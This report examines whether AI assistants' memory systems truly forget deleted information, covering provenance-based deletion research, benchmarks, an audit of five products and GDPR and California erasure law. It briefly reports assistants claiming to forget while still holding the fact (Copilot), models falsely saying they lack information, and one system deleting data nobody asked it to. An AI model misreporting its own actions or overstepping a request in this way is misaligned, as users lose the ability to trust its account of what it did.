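*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) illustrates the problem with a conversation of eight messages. In message 1 the user says "I live in Paris", and in message 2 the model replies "Got it. You're in Paris". If the user later wants to remove this fact, deleting those two messages is not enough, because anyone reading the model's replies in messages 4 and 8 can still work out where the user lives.

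The same thing happened in a real product. In August 2026 Ohrimenko told Gemini "I live in Paris", then asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. She deleted the statement, the question about the river and both replies, which removed every mention of Paris. Gemini's other answers remained, including a warning against swimming in the Seine and a list of museums that began with the Louvre. She then asked Gemini to write a paragraph naming a preferred city for a job application, and it named Paris. She wasn't in France at the time, so Gemini can't have taken the city from her location.

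To delete a fact properly, the software has to know which replies the model wrote with that fact in view. For any reply m, Ohrimenko defines context(m) as the set of messages the software gave the model when it wrote m. Suppose the contexts in the eight-message conversation were:

context(2) = {1}

context(4) = {1, 3}

context(6) = {5}

context(8) = {1, 7}

The inverse, context⁻¹(m), is the set of replies that had m in their context. For message 1, it contains 2, 4 and 8. The dependence set of a message is then

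Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every m′ in context⁻¹(m)

The set contains the message, every reply the model wrote with that message in its input, every reply it wrote with one of those replies in its input, and so on. Here the process stops after one step, because the software never gave replies 2, 4 or 8 to the model again. So Dep(1) = {1, 2, 4, 8}, and deleting message 1 means deleting all four. Reply 6 can stay, since the model wrote it from message 5 alone.

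The later steps matter when a fact is passed from one reply to another. In another version of the example, the model sees only the last five messages. When it writes reply 8, it sees messages 3 to 7, but not "I live in Paris" in message 1. Reply 8 still reveals the location because the model took it from reply 4, which it wrote when message 1 was visible. An assistant that sees only recent messages may therefore still retain information from older ones.

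### A system that keeps track

Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM that applies this definition. It sits between the user and a language model that has no memory of its own. DeLLM stores all messages in a database and keeps a provenance graph, which has an arrow from each message to every reply generated with that message in context.

When the user asks a question, DeLLM searches the database for the most similar messages, gives the model up to five of them, and records an arrow from each one to the new reply. When the user asks it to delete something, DeLLM finds the matching messages and deletes them, along with everything it can reach by following the arrows. It doesn't store the request, because a message like "Forget that I live in Paris" would put the fact back in the database.

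In the tests, simulated users shared facts, asked the system to delete some of them, and then asked about them. One set of facts described 100 invented people, and the other described fictional authors. The comparison systems had an ordinary memory and an instruction to delete whatever the user asked them to. The table shows how often each system answered correctly about the facts it was asked to delete, so a lower score after deletion is better.

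| System | Invented people, before (%) | After (%) | Fictional authors, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, ordinary memory | 100 | 96 | 75 | 70 |
| GPT-4.1 nano with DeLLM | 100 | 2.5 | 95 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5 nano, ordinary memory | 100 | 98.5 | 89 | 95 |
| GPT-5 nano with DeLLM | 100 | 2.5 | 92.5 | 37.5 |

With ordinary memory, the request to forget made almost no difference. GPT-5 nano got better at the questions about authors, perhaps because the request had just repeated the facts. DeLLM's remaining correct answers about authors were apparently guesses, since the same models scored 32.5 and 35 percent with no memory. After the deletion, DeLLM answered questions about the other facts at least as well as before.

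A simpler method is to delete every message whose meaning is close enough to the request. In a test on 20 of the invented people, Ohrimenko had to set the threshold for "close enough" very low before this method removed as much as DeLLM did. At that threshold, accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100 to 25.8 percent because the method had deleted so much else. A stricter threshold kept accuracy at 86 percent but left 9 percent of the unwanted facts recoverable. The right threshold also varied between sets of conversations, so a provider couldn't choose one that worked for everybody.

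### What the strict rule costs

DeLLM deletes every reply written with the unwanted message in context, whether or not the reply used it. If the user's address was in context when the model wrote a recipe, deleting the address also deletes the recipe.

In an ordinary chat, this could delete nearly everything. Chat software normally gives the model the previous exchange along with each new question, so each reply depends on the one before it, and deleting an early message means deleting the rest of the conversation. DeLLM mostly avoids this by giving the model only a few relevant messages, but its answers are less accurate. On 100 long conversations between people, it answered 79 and 69 percent of questions correctly with the two models, compared with 84 and 76 percent when the models were given everything. A model also can't interpret a request such as "make that shorter" without the latest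 exchange, so a real product could hardly leave it out.

Summaries are even harder to handle, because a derived memory such as ChatGPT's profile draws on many chats and may influence any later answer. If a user deletes one remark from May, the strict rule would require deleting the profile and every answer that relied on it. Ohrimenko suggests recording which messages went into each summary, so that the software can write a new one from the messages that remain. This fixes the summary but not the earlier answers that relied on it.

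A provider could relax the rule by deleting only replies that had the message directly in context. In the example with the five-message window, reply 8 would survive and reveal the location. The provider could also try to measure how much each message influenced each reply and keep the replies with little influence, though a wrong estimate would leave the fact in place. Ohrimenko also suggests showing users everything the software proposes to delete, explaining why each item is there, and letting them decide, which is probably the best option for most users. A user may accept losing 30 replies to hide a diagnosis but would not do so to correct an old address.

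### Copies that the graph misses

The arrows in DeLLM's graph lead only to replies, because only the model's contexts are recorded. The graph therefore doesn't connect "I live in Paris" to another of the user's own messages, such as "I usually run next to river Seine". *MemCut* (2026), a set of 456 hand-written secrets hidden in long conversations, tests this weakness. After the software deletes the message that discloses a secret, ordinary messages that don't state it can still reveal it when combined. Someone who deletes "I'm pregnant" may leave behind a question about folic acid and mentions of a cancelled sushi dinner and a hospital appointment.

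*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the software deletes a message but keeps a summary of it. The researchers gave an agent a secret code, let the software build a summary, deleted the original message and then asked the agent for the code. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered correctly in 68 percent of cases on one set of 200 and 64 percent on another. An identical agent that had never received the code got none right, so the correct answers must have come from the deleted message.

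The model could, unsurprisingly, read the message, because the summary contained its full text. In a more revealing second experiment, the memory held the code only as three separate parts, with a public rule for combining them. Three models still reconstructed between 61.5 and 99 percent of the codes. The models reconstructed none when the software traced and removed everything that came from the deleted message, but Saleh and colleagues had a complete record of where everything came from. A provider that started keeping such records today would still lack them for years of older memories.

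An assistant can also put a deleted fact back into memory by mentioning it in a reply that the software saves, which creates a new copy to delete. In the cases where Qwen had recovered the code, it could repeat the code in a fresh session 64 of 76 times when nothing had been saved, and 76 of 76 times when the recovered code had been saved.

According to *Forget the Lineage* (2026), deleted text can remain in unused parts of a database, in search indexes, and in backups. The memory system Mem0 copied the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. The model normally can't reach these copies, but an employee or an intruder might. Ohrimenko's definition also allows the software to mark a message as removed without erasing it, provided the model never sees it again. That is enough to stop the assistant from bringing up the subject, but someone who fears a data breach needs the message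 erased.

### Asking in ordinary words

Most people will describe what they want forgotten, as in "forget what I told you about my health", rather than specify message numbers. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, put 135 such requests into invented conversations and tested six memory systems of the kind developers build into assistants. No system fully satisfied more than 1.5 percent of them, and most fully satisfied none.

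To meet that strict standard, a system had to stop revealing the fact, resist five kinds of trick question, learn a similar fact afterwards if the test called for it, and still answer questions about unrelated facts. But the systems also did badly when tested only on whether the fact was gone. The best score was 40.6 percent, and Mem0 scored between 8.5 and 17 percent, depending on its language model.

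Usually the request to forget never reached the memory. Some systems had no way to delete anything and saved the request as one more message. Others deleted too much. LangMem, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, removed facts nobody had asked it to delete, including a street address. The hardest requests were to forget a whole subject or a period of time, which someone may need after a divorce or an illness.

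Products have had similar failures. In August 2026 Ohrimenko told ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget, but the fact came up again in the next exchange. She also removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot said it wouldn't retain the information but later referred to it, because it was still in the chat history. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often such failures happen. The companies acknowledged her reports.

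### What users have to do in ChatGPT and Claude

To remove something ChatGPT has saved, a user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it. OpenAI tells users to also check the memory summary, other regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT from reading new emails, but past conversations that used an email remain. Users also can't delete a single message from a chat, so removing one sentence means deleting the whole conversation.

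Claude users have fewer places to check, but the rules for deletion have changed. With the older memory, users who deleted a conversation could expect its contents to disappear from Claude's summary within 24 hours. With the new memory topics, deleting a conversation leaves the related memories in place. Users have to delete those topics separately or ask Claude to forget them, and a request to forget takes effect in the next conversation.

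| What the user does | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a remembered item | The chats that mention it remain | The chats that mention it remain |
| Deletes the chat | A separate saved memory can remain | Related topics remain |
| Turns memory off | Past chats remain, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if memory comes back on | "Pause" keeps the memories, and "Reset" permanently deletes them all |

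Anthropic's change has some merit. People delete old chats to tidy up, and someone who deletes a conversation about recipes may not want Claude to forget that they can't eat nuts. But a user who learned the old rule could delete a long conversation about leaving their husband and assume that Claude would forget it by the next day. The information would still be in Claude's memory, and the user would have less reason to look for it.

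Both groups would be better off if, when a user deletes a chat, Claude asked, "This chat also led to three memories. Delete them too?" The question takes a second to answer. To ask it, the software must record which chat each memory came from. Users need the same record to check whether a memory is true.

In both Claude and ChatGPT, deleting a memory but keeping the chat it came from is less effective than deleting both. On Claude's paid plans, a search of past chats can find the fact again. In ChatGPT, the process called dreaming could put a fact from an old chat back into the memory summary.

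### Silence, deletion and training

ChatGPT's memory summary has an option called "Don't mention this again", which OpenAI says reduces future references to the information but doesn't delete the source. This can be better than deletion. Someone whose mother has died, for example, may not want ChatGPT to suggest birthday presents for her, but may want to keep their conversations about her. It's the wrong choice for someone who worries about who might see the information, because the source is still there.

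"Forget" is ambiguous. A user who says "forget the Paris address" might want ChatGPT to stop bringing it up, erase it, or replace it with a new one. If the assistant can't tell which, it should ask before doing something the user can't reverse.

Removing information from a trained model is a separate problem. Some of the people Xu and colleagues surveyed worried that what they had said had been "ingested by the model". An assistant's memory feature doesn't do this by itself, but if the provider has used a conversation for training, deleting the chat won't reverse its effect on the model's weights. Researchers call attempts to reverse that effect machine unlearning. Ohrimenko describes two main approaches. Retraining the model, or parts of it, without the data removes the influence completely but takes a lot of computation. Adjusting the existing weights takes less, but people may still be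 able to extract the information afterwards.

For most users, it is much easier to opt out of training in the settings before the company uses a conversation than to undo the training afterwards. Deleting a detail from memory and chat history is still more urgent, because an assistant is far more likely to repeat it from there than from training.

### An audit of five products

FORGETMENOT, an audit by Jarin and colleagues, is the fullest test of deletion in actual products. In June and July 2026, they opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two people and gave each 83 personal details, from a date of birth to medical conditions and family conflicts. They chose unusual values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess.

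The auditors revealed these details to the assistants in two ways. In some accounts, they mentioned the details during ordinary tasks, such as asking for help with an email. In others, they pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this", as a user might when copying a message from elsewhere. They then asked for each detail directly ("Do you remember my...?") and tried to elicit it indirectly, for example by claiming to be in a hurry or by setting a task that required it. They did this with all memory on, again after deleting the chats, and again after also deleting the saved memories.

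The audit first shows that users have trouble finding what they want to delete because memory pages can omit details the assistant still remembers. After the auditors deleted the chats from the accounts with ordinary conversations, direct questions revealed on average 21.2 percentage points more of the 83 details than the memory pages did, or about 18 more details per person. The gap was 31.3 points for ChatGPT, 34.9 for Copilot, and zero for Claude. With the pasted text, the average gap rose to 25.5 points.

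After full deletion, all five products still revealed some details. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the true detail. The last column averages these percentages over direct and indirect questions and both kinds of account.

| Product | Direct questions, ordinary chats (%) | Direct questions, pasted text (%) | Overall mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
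| Replika | 13.4 | 17.8 | 15.4 |
| Copilot | 23.8 | 1.9 | 10.4 |
| Gemini | 0.0 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Claude | 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.1 |

Deleting the saved memories made a much larger difference in some products than in others. In the accounts with ordinary chats, Claude's rate on direct questions fell from 10.1 to 0.6 percent, while ChatGPT's fell only from 35 to 26.7 percent. Copilot's rate hardly changed in those accounts, from 24.8 to 23.8 percent, but it fell from 33.3 to 1.9 percent in the accounts with pasted text. A consistent policy of keeping or deleting information wouldn't produce that pattern. Copilot may store the two kinds of information differently, or its deletions may have taken longer in one set of accounts.

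The details ChatGPT revealed included ulcerative colitis, estrangement from parents and the approval of a work visa. Replika revealed self-harm. Even a low overall rate of disclosure matters when the details revealed include facts like these.

### Did the auditors wait long enough?

Jarin and colleagues waited 48 hours after deletion before asking their questions, so the changes could spread through the companies' systems. But OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. When a user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to chat history, OpenAI schedules the information ChatGPT has remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days.

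OpenAI keeps the logs for safety and debugging, and they shouldn't affect ChatGPT's answers, so keeping them doesn't excuse an answer that reveals a deleted fact. Information remembered from past chats could explain such an answer, since ChatGPT uses that information until it is gone. The auditors deleted ChatGPT's saved memories and chats, but their description of the procedure doesn't mention the memory summary, which has its own delete button. If their accounts had a summary, it may have held some of the details. In Gemini, the option to delete all memories wasn't available, so the auditors deleted the account's activity instead.

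The audit also had no control group like the agents in Saleh and colleagues' experiment that had never received the secret. A few of the recorded leaks may be lucky guesses, since an assistant could guess that someone drinks occasionally or is in a relationship, though it's very unlikely to guess ulcerative colitis. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, especially the low ones for Claude and Gemini.

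The audit is strong evidence that someone who deleted their ChatGPT memories and chats in mid-2026 couldn't count on the information being out of reach two days later. That may already be too long for a user whose partner is about to look through their phone. The audit doesn't establish that the information stayed there for good. Testing that would require deleting the summary as well, asking again after day 30, and comparing the answers with those from an account that had never contained the facts.

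### Should users be able to undo a deletion?

A waiting period can also help users by giving them time to undo a mistaken deletion. Someone who means to delete an old address may press the wrong button and lose five years of notes about their asthma. Claude's "Reset memory" can't be undone. Mistakes also become more likely as deletion becomes more thorough, because a system that traces a fact through every reply will sometimes delete useful information along with it. A user who has relied on the assistant to remember that information may be unable to recreate it.

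But an undo period preserves information that some people are trying to destroy. A woman who deletes a conversation about a shelter because her husband checks her phone would be in danger if the app kept it in a "Recently deleted" folder. Someone who deletes information because they fear an investigation has a similar problem, since the provider can be forced to hand over what it still has.

Xu and colleagues built a prototype that handles part of this. When a user discusses a subject they have chosen to protect, the software immediately keeps the conversation out of the assistant's memory, but deletes it only after a countdown, normally of 24 hours. Until then, the user can decide to keep it. The conversation stays in the chat list during the countdown, so anyone holding the phone can read it.

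A provider could offer two kinds of deletion, both of which hide the conversation at once. "Delete, with seven days to undo" would suit most people, and "Delete now, permanently" would suit those in danger. The two buttons should appear together, because a frightened person won't search the settings for the second one. Someone who merely opens the app shouldn't see the undo option. Requiring the account password to restore a conversation would help against a thief, though less against a partner who knows the password.

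Showing users what they are about to delete would prevent many mistakes without keeping any deleted data. But people may approve a long list without reading it, so this doesn't fully replace an undo.

OpenAI's 30-day logs have the disadvantages of both approaches. A deleted memory still exists for up to a month, but OpenAI's help page doesn't offer users a way to restore it. If a company has to keep deleted information for safety reasons, it should at least consider letting users recover what they deleted by mistake.

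### What may an assistant truthfully say?

An assistant should never give an assurance like Copilot's, that it wouldn't retain a fact, without checking. A language model can write "I've forgotten that" whether or not it has deleted anything. It should say so only after the deletion tool has reported success, and should claim only what the tool did. A provider can make this more reliable by having the software itself show how many memories and chats it has deleted, so that the user doesn't have to trust the model's wording.

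Suppressing a fact makes honesty harder later. One approach in the study by Xie and colleagues gave the model the entire conversation, including the request to forget, and relied on it to obey. The study gave the model credit for answering "I don't have that information", though the information was still in its context. That answer helps keep a secret, but it's false. If the user has only asked ChatGPT not to mention something, a truthful answer would be "You asked me not to bring that up, but it's still in your past chats." This could alert someone else using the account that there is something to find, so a user who needs to hide the fact should delete it.

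The assistant should also avoid repeating what it has just deleted. Saying "I've forgotten that you're pregnant" puts the pregnancy back into the chat, so the assistant should instead say "I've deleted the memory you asked about." Users who aren't sure which memory it was can look at the receipt.

A model can't tell whether a backup still contains the text the user wants forgotten, whether the provider has already trained on it, or whether a court has ordered the provider to suspend deletion. It also can't guarantee that the provider has met its legal duty to erase personal data. It can repeat the provider's published rules, as long as it makes clear that it hasn't observed whether the provider followed them.

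If a user asks ChatGPT to forget where they live, an accurate reply might be: "I've deleted the saved memory about your address. The chat where you told me still exists, and other chats may mention it, so you'd need to delete those too if you want it gone. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days." This is less comforting than "Done, I've forgotten it", but the user learns that there is more to delete.

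## What does data protection law require?

A user who has deleted everything an assistant lets them delete, but still doubts that the information is gone, can make a legal demand. In Europe, the main basis for such a demand is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU. National authorities enforce the rules and can fine a company that ignores people's rights up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 82 also lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a violation.

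The GDPR is older than any of these assistants, so applying it to a stored memory takes some interpretation.

### Is a guess about the user personal data?

Personal data are any information relating to an identifiable person, so a note such as "User is allergic to penicillin" clearly qualifies when it is attached to someone's account. An inference such as "User seems lonely" is a less obvious case, because the user never supplied it and it may be false.

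In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant wanted to see his exam paper, and the EU's Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. Opinions and assessments count as personal data if their content, purpose or effect links them to a person. The note about loneliness is linked to the user in all three ways. It describes the user, the provider stores it to tailor their answers, and it changes the answers they get. The note is personal data even if it is wrong, since otherwise nobody could use the right to have false personal data corrected.

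Derived memories, like saved ones, almost certainly fall under the GDPR. A provider might cite an earlier judgment, *YS* (2014), to argue otherwise. People applying for Dutch residence permits could see the facts about themselves in their case files, but the Court held that an official's legal analysis of those facts was not itself personal data. One reason was that an applicant couldn't check the analysis for accuracy as they could check their date of birth. By contrast, nobody is better placed than the user to check a memory summary that describes them as lonely.

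### Who is responsible, and what about friends?

Most of the duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed. For a personal account, the controller is the provider, which decides what the assistant saves, how long to keep it and what else to do with it.

At work, the employer usually decides what the data is used for, which makes it the controller. The provider is then a processor, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf. In its guidelines *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, takes this view of companies that supply another organisation with a complete AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence. An employee who wants a workplace assistant to forget something would therefore normally ask their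 employer. If the provider also uses the data for its own purposes, such as training models, it is generally a controller for that use.

A user might tell Claude that their friend Anna has coeliac disease so that it can help plan a dinner. The GDPR doesn't apply to what people do "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", so the user owes Anna nothing under it. But companies that provide the means for such activities are still bound, according to the regulation's preamble, reprinted in *GDPR recitals and articles* (2017).

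The law lets Anna ask Anthropic whether it holds data about her and demand that it erase that data, but she is unlikely to know the entry exists. Anthropic would have to find one Anna among a great many accounts, and Article 11 doesn't require a company to collect more information just to identify someone. Showing her the entry could also reveal what the user said in private, and her right to a copy must not harm other people's rights. The assistant protects Anna better by saving "one guest can't eat gluten" without her name.

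The household exemption also has limits for the user. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under an earlier law, a Swedish churchgoer described her fellow volunteers on a web page and mentioned that one had injured her foot. The Court held that this was not a household activity because anyone on the internet could read the page. The exemption doesn't cover work either, so a therapist who keeps notes about clients in a personal ChatGPT account becomes a controller and takes on the legal duties of that role toward every client.

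### What may the provider keep, and for how long?

Under the general principles in Article 5 of the GDPR, a controller must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and may not use the data in ways incompatible with them. The data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what those purposes require, and the controller may keep them in identifiable form only for as long as it needs them for those purposes.

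These principles are hard to apply to an assistant's memory. A provider that states its purpose as "giving more helpful answers" can justify keeping nearly anything, since almost any fact about a person might improve some future answer. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on AI agents by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly so as to cover everything an agent might do, and tells them not to give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". The report gives the ICO's early thinking and isn't formal guidance, but if regulators applied that advice strictly, much of what ChatGPT saves without being asked would be hard to defend.

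A user's request makes the purpose of a record much clearer. Someone who says "Remember that I'm allergic to penicillin" has specified what the record is for, and the record remains necessary for as long as they might take antibiotics. An unprompted note that a user is anxious about their career has no comparable purpose and no obvious end date. So the principles favour roughly the same default as the ethical arguments, which is to keep what the user asked the system to remember and let the system's own inferences expire.

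The GDPR doesn't specify how many days personal data may be kept. The AEPD recommends strict retention periods for different categories of data, and automatic removal of unused or outdated entries from long-term memory. Removing outdated entries makes sense, but removing unused ones could be dangerous in a personal assistant that tracks a drug allergy. The AEPD wrote its advice for organisations that use agents in their own work, and expressly excluded domestic use. A company whose agent handles complaints has little reason to remember a customer who never returns, but a person who asks an assistant to remember something usually wants it kept.

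Data must also be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct, without delay, data that are inaccurate given what they are used for. A chat from May in which someone wrote "I'm going to Singapore in July" remains an accurate record of what they wrote, even if they later cancelled the trip. But if the assistant uses a memory to answer questions about the present, the entry "You went to Singapore in July 2026" is false. UK law defines inaccurate data as incorrect or misleading on a matter of fact, which would also cover a true entry that gives a false impression. The ICO adds that a mistake in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions.

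The law requires "every reasonable step" rather than perfection, so one wrong entry doesn't prove that a provider has broken it. A provider would have more trouble defending a system that regularly recorded plans as events that had happened, without evidence that they had.

### Health, religion and other sensitive facts

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions, sex life or sexual orientation, among other special categories, unless an exception applies. For most personal data, a company can rely on its contract with the user or on its own legitimate interests, if the user's interests don't outweigh them. Neither is enough for health data. The exception that best fits a consumer assistant is explicit consent, which requires the user to clearly state that they agree to the processing for a specified purpose.

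A setting that is on by default isn't explicit consent. Claude's opt-in setting for sensitive topics is much closer to it, though a single switch covering all sensitive subjects could be more specific. ChatGPT's practice looks harder to defend. It had saved health information about many of the people Dash and colleagues studied, and those people had asked for very few of their entries. OpenAI might argue that someone who types a symptom into a chat and asks for advice consents to its use for that answer. It is harder to argue that they also consented to a permanent note.

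Consent must also be a genuine choice. According to the ICO, a service could offer that choice by working properly without sensitive data, or by giving more personalisation to people who choose to share it. An assistant that refused to remember appointments unless the user also let it remember their diagnoses would probably not be offering a genuine choice.

A note that records a practical need instead of a diagnosis may still fall under Article 9. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that the article also covers data from which people can deduce a sensitive fact. The court found that publishing a partner's name, for example, could reveal someone's sexual orientation. On that reasoning, "Suggest only places I can reach without stairs" may be health data. It is still better than storing the diagnosis, because it reveals less to an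 intruder or an advertiser, but the provider should treat it with the same care. The ICO expects organisations to consider whether an agent could infer such facts while doing something else. If it could, they should find a lawful basis and tell people, or limit the agent's ability to infer them.

Facts about friends raise the hardest problem. Anna never consented, and it is difficult to find another exception that would let Anthropic keep an entry about her illness. An assistant that picks a friend's diagnosis out of a long conversation and saves it has itself chosen to record it, whereas an email company that stores messages about other people's health keeps whatever its customers write.

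### Seeing the record and correcting it

Under Article 15, a user can ask whether a company is processing their data and get a copy. The company must also explain why it uses the data, who has received it, how long it expects to keep it or how it decides this, and where it got any data that didn't come from the user.

A derived memory is personal data, so the user has a right to a copy of it. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the copy must reproduce all the data faithfully and intelligibly, and be complete enough for the person to check them. If a provider's memory page leaves things out, as several assistants' pages do, the provider can't answer a request just by pointing to that page and must include the entries behind it. It may withhold some material to protect other people or trade secrets, but according to the law's preamble, this shouldn't lead it to refuse everything. It is less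 certain whether a user can also see internal data such as relevance scores.

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement. The user with the cancelled trip can have the false entry changed. Someone who objects to the note "User seems lonely" may have no clear fact to correct, but they can ask the provider to record their disagreement or erase the note.

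While the provider checks a disputed entry, the user can demand restriction under Article 18, which means the provider keeps the entry but generally may not use it. This would suit a disputed medication record, because the assistant would stop relying on it and the provider would keep the only copy. Providers would have to build this feature, though, because the memory controls described earlier let users delete, edit or silence entries, but not restrict them.

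### One request to erase a diagnosis

Suppose a user in Madrid agreed that an assistant could save health information, then told it in March about an epilepsy diagnosis. On 3 November 2026, the user asks the provider to erase that information.

Users don't need to mention Article 17 or use a special form to request erasure. Typing "erase my diagnosis" to the assistant might count as a request, but it would be hard to prove that the company received it, so the provider's privacy form or email address is safer. It also helps to list what the request covers: saved memories, the summary, the chats, the assistant's replies and any uploaded files. If the request comes from the user's own account, the provider normally has no reason to ask for a passport. It may ask for more proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts.

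The right to erasure applies only on one of six grounds, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that brings the national authorities together, sets out in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). It applies if the data are no longer necessary, if the person has withdrawn consent and nothing else justifies the processing, if the person has successfully objected to the processing, if the processing was unlawful, if another law requires erasure, or if an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent. Our user withdraws consent, and the provider will struggle to find another basis for keeping the health data because a contract alone can't justify it.

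The provider then has to check five exceptions, which let it keep data to the extent that it needs them for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or official task, public health, archiving or research in the public interest, or legal claims. None of these covers an epilepsy diagnosis in an ordinary chat. A court order to preserve records could change that, but the mere possibility of a future lawsuit shouldn't be enough to justify keeping every user's medical history.

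Next, the provider has to find the data, including the copies in summaries and replies. If it hasn't recorded where its stored memories came from, it can't be sure it has found every copy. It must also notify anyone to whom it disclosed the diagnosis, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

The provider must erase the data "without undue delay" and tell the user what it has done within one month of receiving the request, by 3 December. If the request is complex or the user has made many, the provider can take two more months, until 3 February 2027, but only if it explains the delay by 3 December. If it refuses the request, it must tell the user by 3 December, give its reasons and explain how to complain or go to court. OpenAI keeps logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, which roughly matches the one-month deadline, but that deadline is for replying and doesn't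 entitle a company to put off erasing the data until then.

If the provider ignores the request, the user can complain to the AEPD for free. The AEPD may have to work with the authority in the country where the provider has its European headquarters, which for large technology companies is often Ireland.

### What 32 authorities found

During 2025, 32 authorities across Europe investigated how organisations handle erasure. They contacted 7,943 organisations and received answers from 764, most of them public bodies. Some could answer anonymously. The EDPB reports that almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". The results are probably a little flattering, because some organisations that did not reply may have had no procedure to describe.

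Data protection authorities found several problems with how organisations handle erasure requests, all of which can occur without a language model. Seventeen authorities found organisations whose procedure for these requests was missing, incomplete or out of date. Thirteen found that people weren't getting enough information about the right to erasure. Some organisations couldn't locate all the data about a person, and one thought that personal data in emails were outside the scope of a request by default. Others thought that letting people close an account was enough, even though they kept the data in their own systems. Users may likewise believe that deleting a chatbot app from their phone erases the data the company holds.

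Half the authorities were worried about backups. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup can be risky, because an organisation may need an intact copy after an attack. Where editing is risky, the organisation should keep a list of erasure requests and apply them again whenever it restores the backup. Otherwise, restoring a backup after a system failure could return a deleted diagnosis to an assistant's memory. The EDPB has not settled how long data may stay in a backup before the delay becomes "undue", and is considering guidance.

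Some organisations anonymised data instead of deleting it, often badly. Information is anonymous only if nobody can reasonably identify the person from it, and replacing a name with a code doesn't achieve that. This matters particularly for conversations, because a neighbour could still recognise someone from two years of chats about their job, town, children and illness, even with the name removed.

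Most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. Providers of AI assistants may receive many more, because people tell assistants so much and regret some of it. A provider with hundreds of millions of users can't have a legal team review every request to erase a diagnosis, so it needs software that handles most requests correctly without anyone checking.

The fines the EDPB mentions are small. The Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring requests, and a Finnish parking company ended up paying €70,000 for several failures, including keeping data it no longer needed. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the legal maximum would be €400 million. Authorities often close a case once the company erases the data, and the Irish authority settled most of its complaints amicably. That may be the quickest result for the person who complained,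 but it does little for the next user with the same problem.

### What regulators want agents' memory to look like

The AEPD's guidelines are the more practical of the two documents on agents because they cover how to design memory. An organisation has to build in ways to honour the rights of access, correction, erasure, restriction and objection from the start. For this, the AEPD recommends a catalogue of what the memory holds, with tools to search it, delete entries, limit their use and trace who has accessed them. It also suggests separating memory by task, case or user, so that information from one doesn't turn up in another. Claude similarly keeps separate memories for projects.

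It also suggests letting users switch persistent memory off, and notes that this is different from telling the model to ignore a stored entry. The provider remains responsible for the entry after such an instruction.

The guidelines also cover logs, which the AEPD calls a kind of "shadow memory". An organisation needs logs of who has accessed what in order to investigate a breach. But when one language model serves many tasks, its logs can collect personal information from all of them. The AEPD therefore recommends that the model keep almost nothing about the content of requests, and that the organisation store any necessary records separately for each task. Records of where a memory came from raise the same problem. A record showing that a memory came from a chat about epilepsy can help a provider find every copy, but it is also personal data, and the provider has to erase the record along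 with the memory.

The ICO is more worried about personal assistants gathering information from every part of someone's life. It lists that concentration of data as a risk in itself, and says complex data flows between agents may make it harder to remove information when someone withdraws consent. Neither regulator has tested a product against these ideas, and an authority would still have to prove that a particular company broke a specific rule.

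### How California differs

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents a right to have larger businesses delete their data. This right is in some respects simpler to use than the GDPR's.

| | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| What the person can have deleted | Personal data about them, including inferences | Personal information the business collected from them |
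| Reason required | One of six grounds | None |
| Time to respond | One month, plus two if complex | 45 days, plus another 45 if necessary |
| Keeping data for internal use | Only under the five exceptions | Allowed for some uses the person would reasonably expect |
| Backups | No settled rule | The business can wait until it restores or next uses the backup |
| If the business refuses | Complaint to an authority, or court | Complaint to state regulators; people can sue only over certain data breaches |

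California's right to delete covers personal information a business has "collected from" the consumer. A user who tells an assistant "I can't sleep since the divorce" can therefore have that statement deleted, but a memory such as "User seems lonely" comes from the provider's software. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses must disclose such inferences when a consumer asks what they hold. Because the right to delete is worded more narrowly, a Californian might be entitled to see a derived memory but not to have it deleted. A provider could argue either way, since the memory contains information the user supplied. Users would be much better off if companies offered the same deletion everywhere.

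The exception for internal uses probably doesn't apply either. It lets a business keep information for purposes that match what the customer expects from the relationship. People expect an assistant with memory to remember, but a user who has asked it to forget something can hardly still expect that.

### Could the European rules change?

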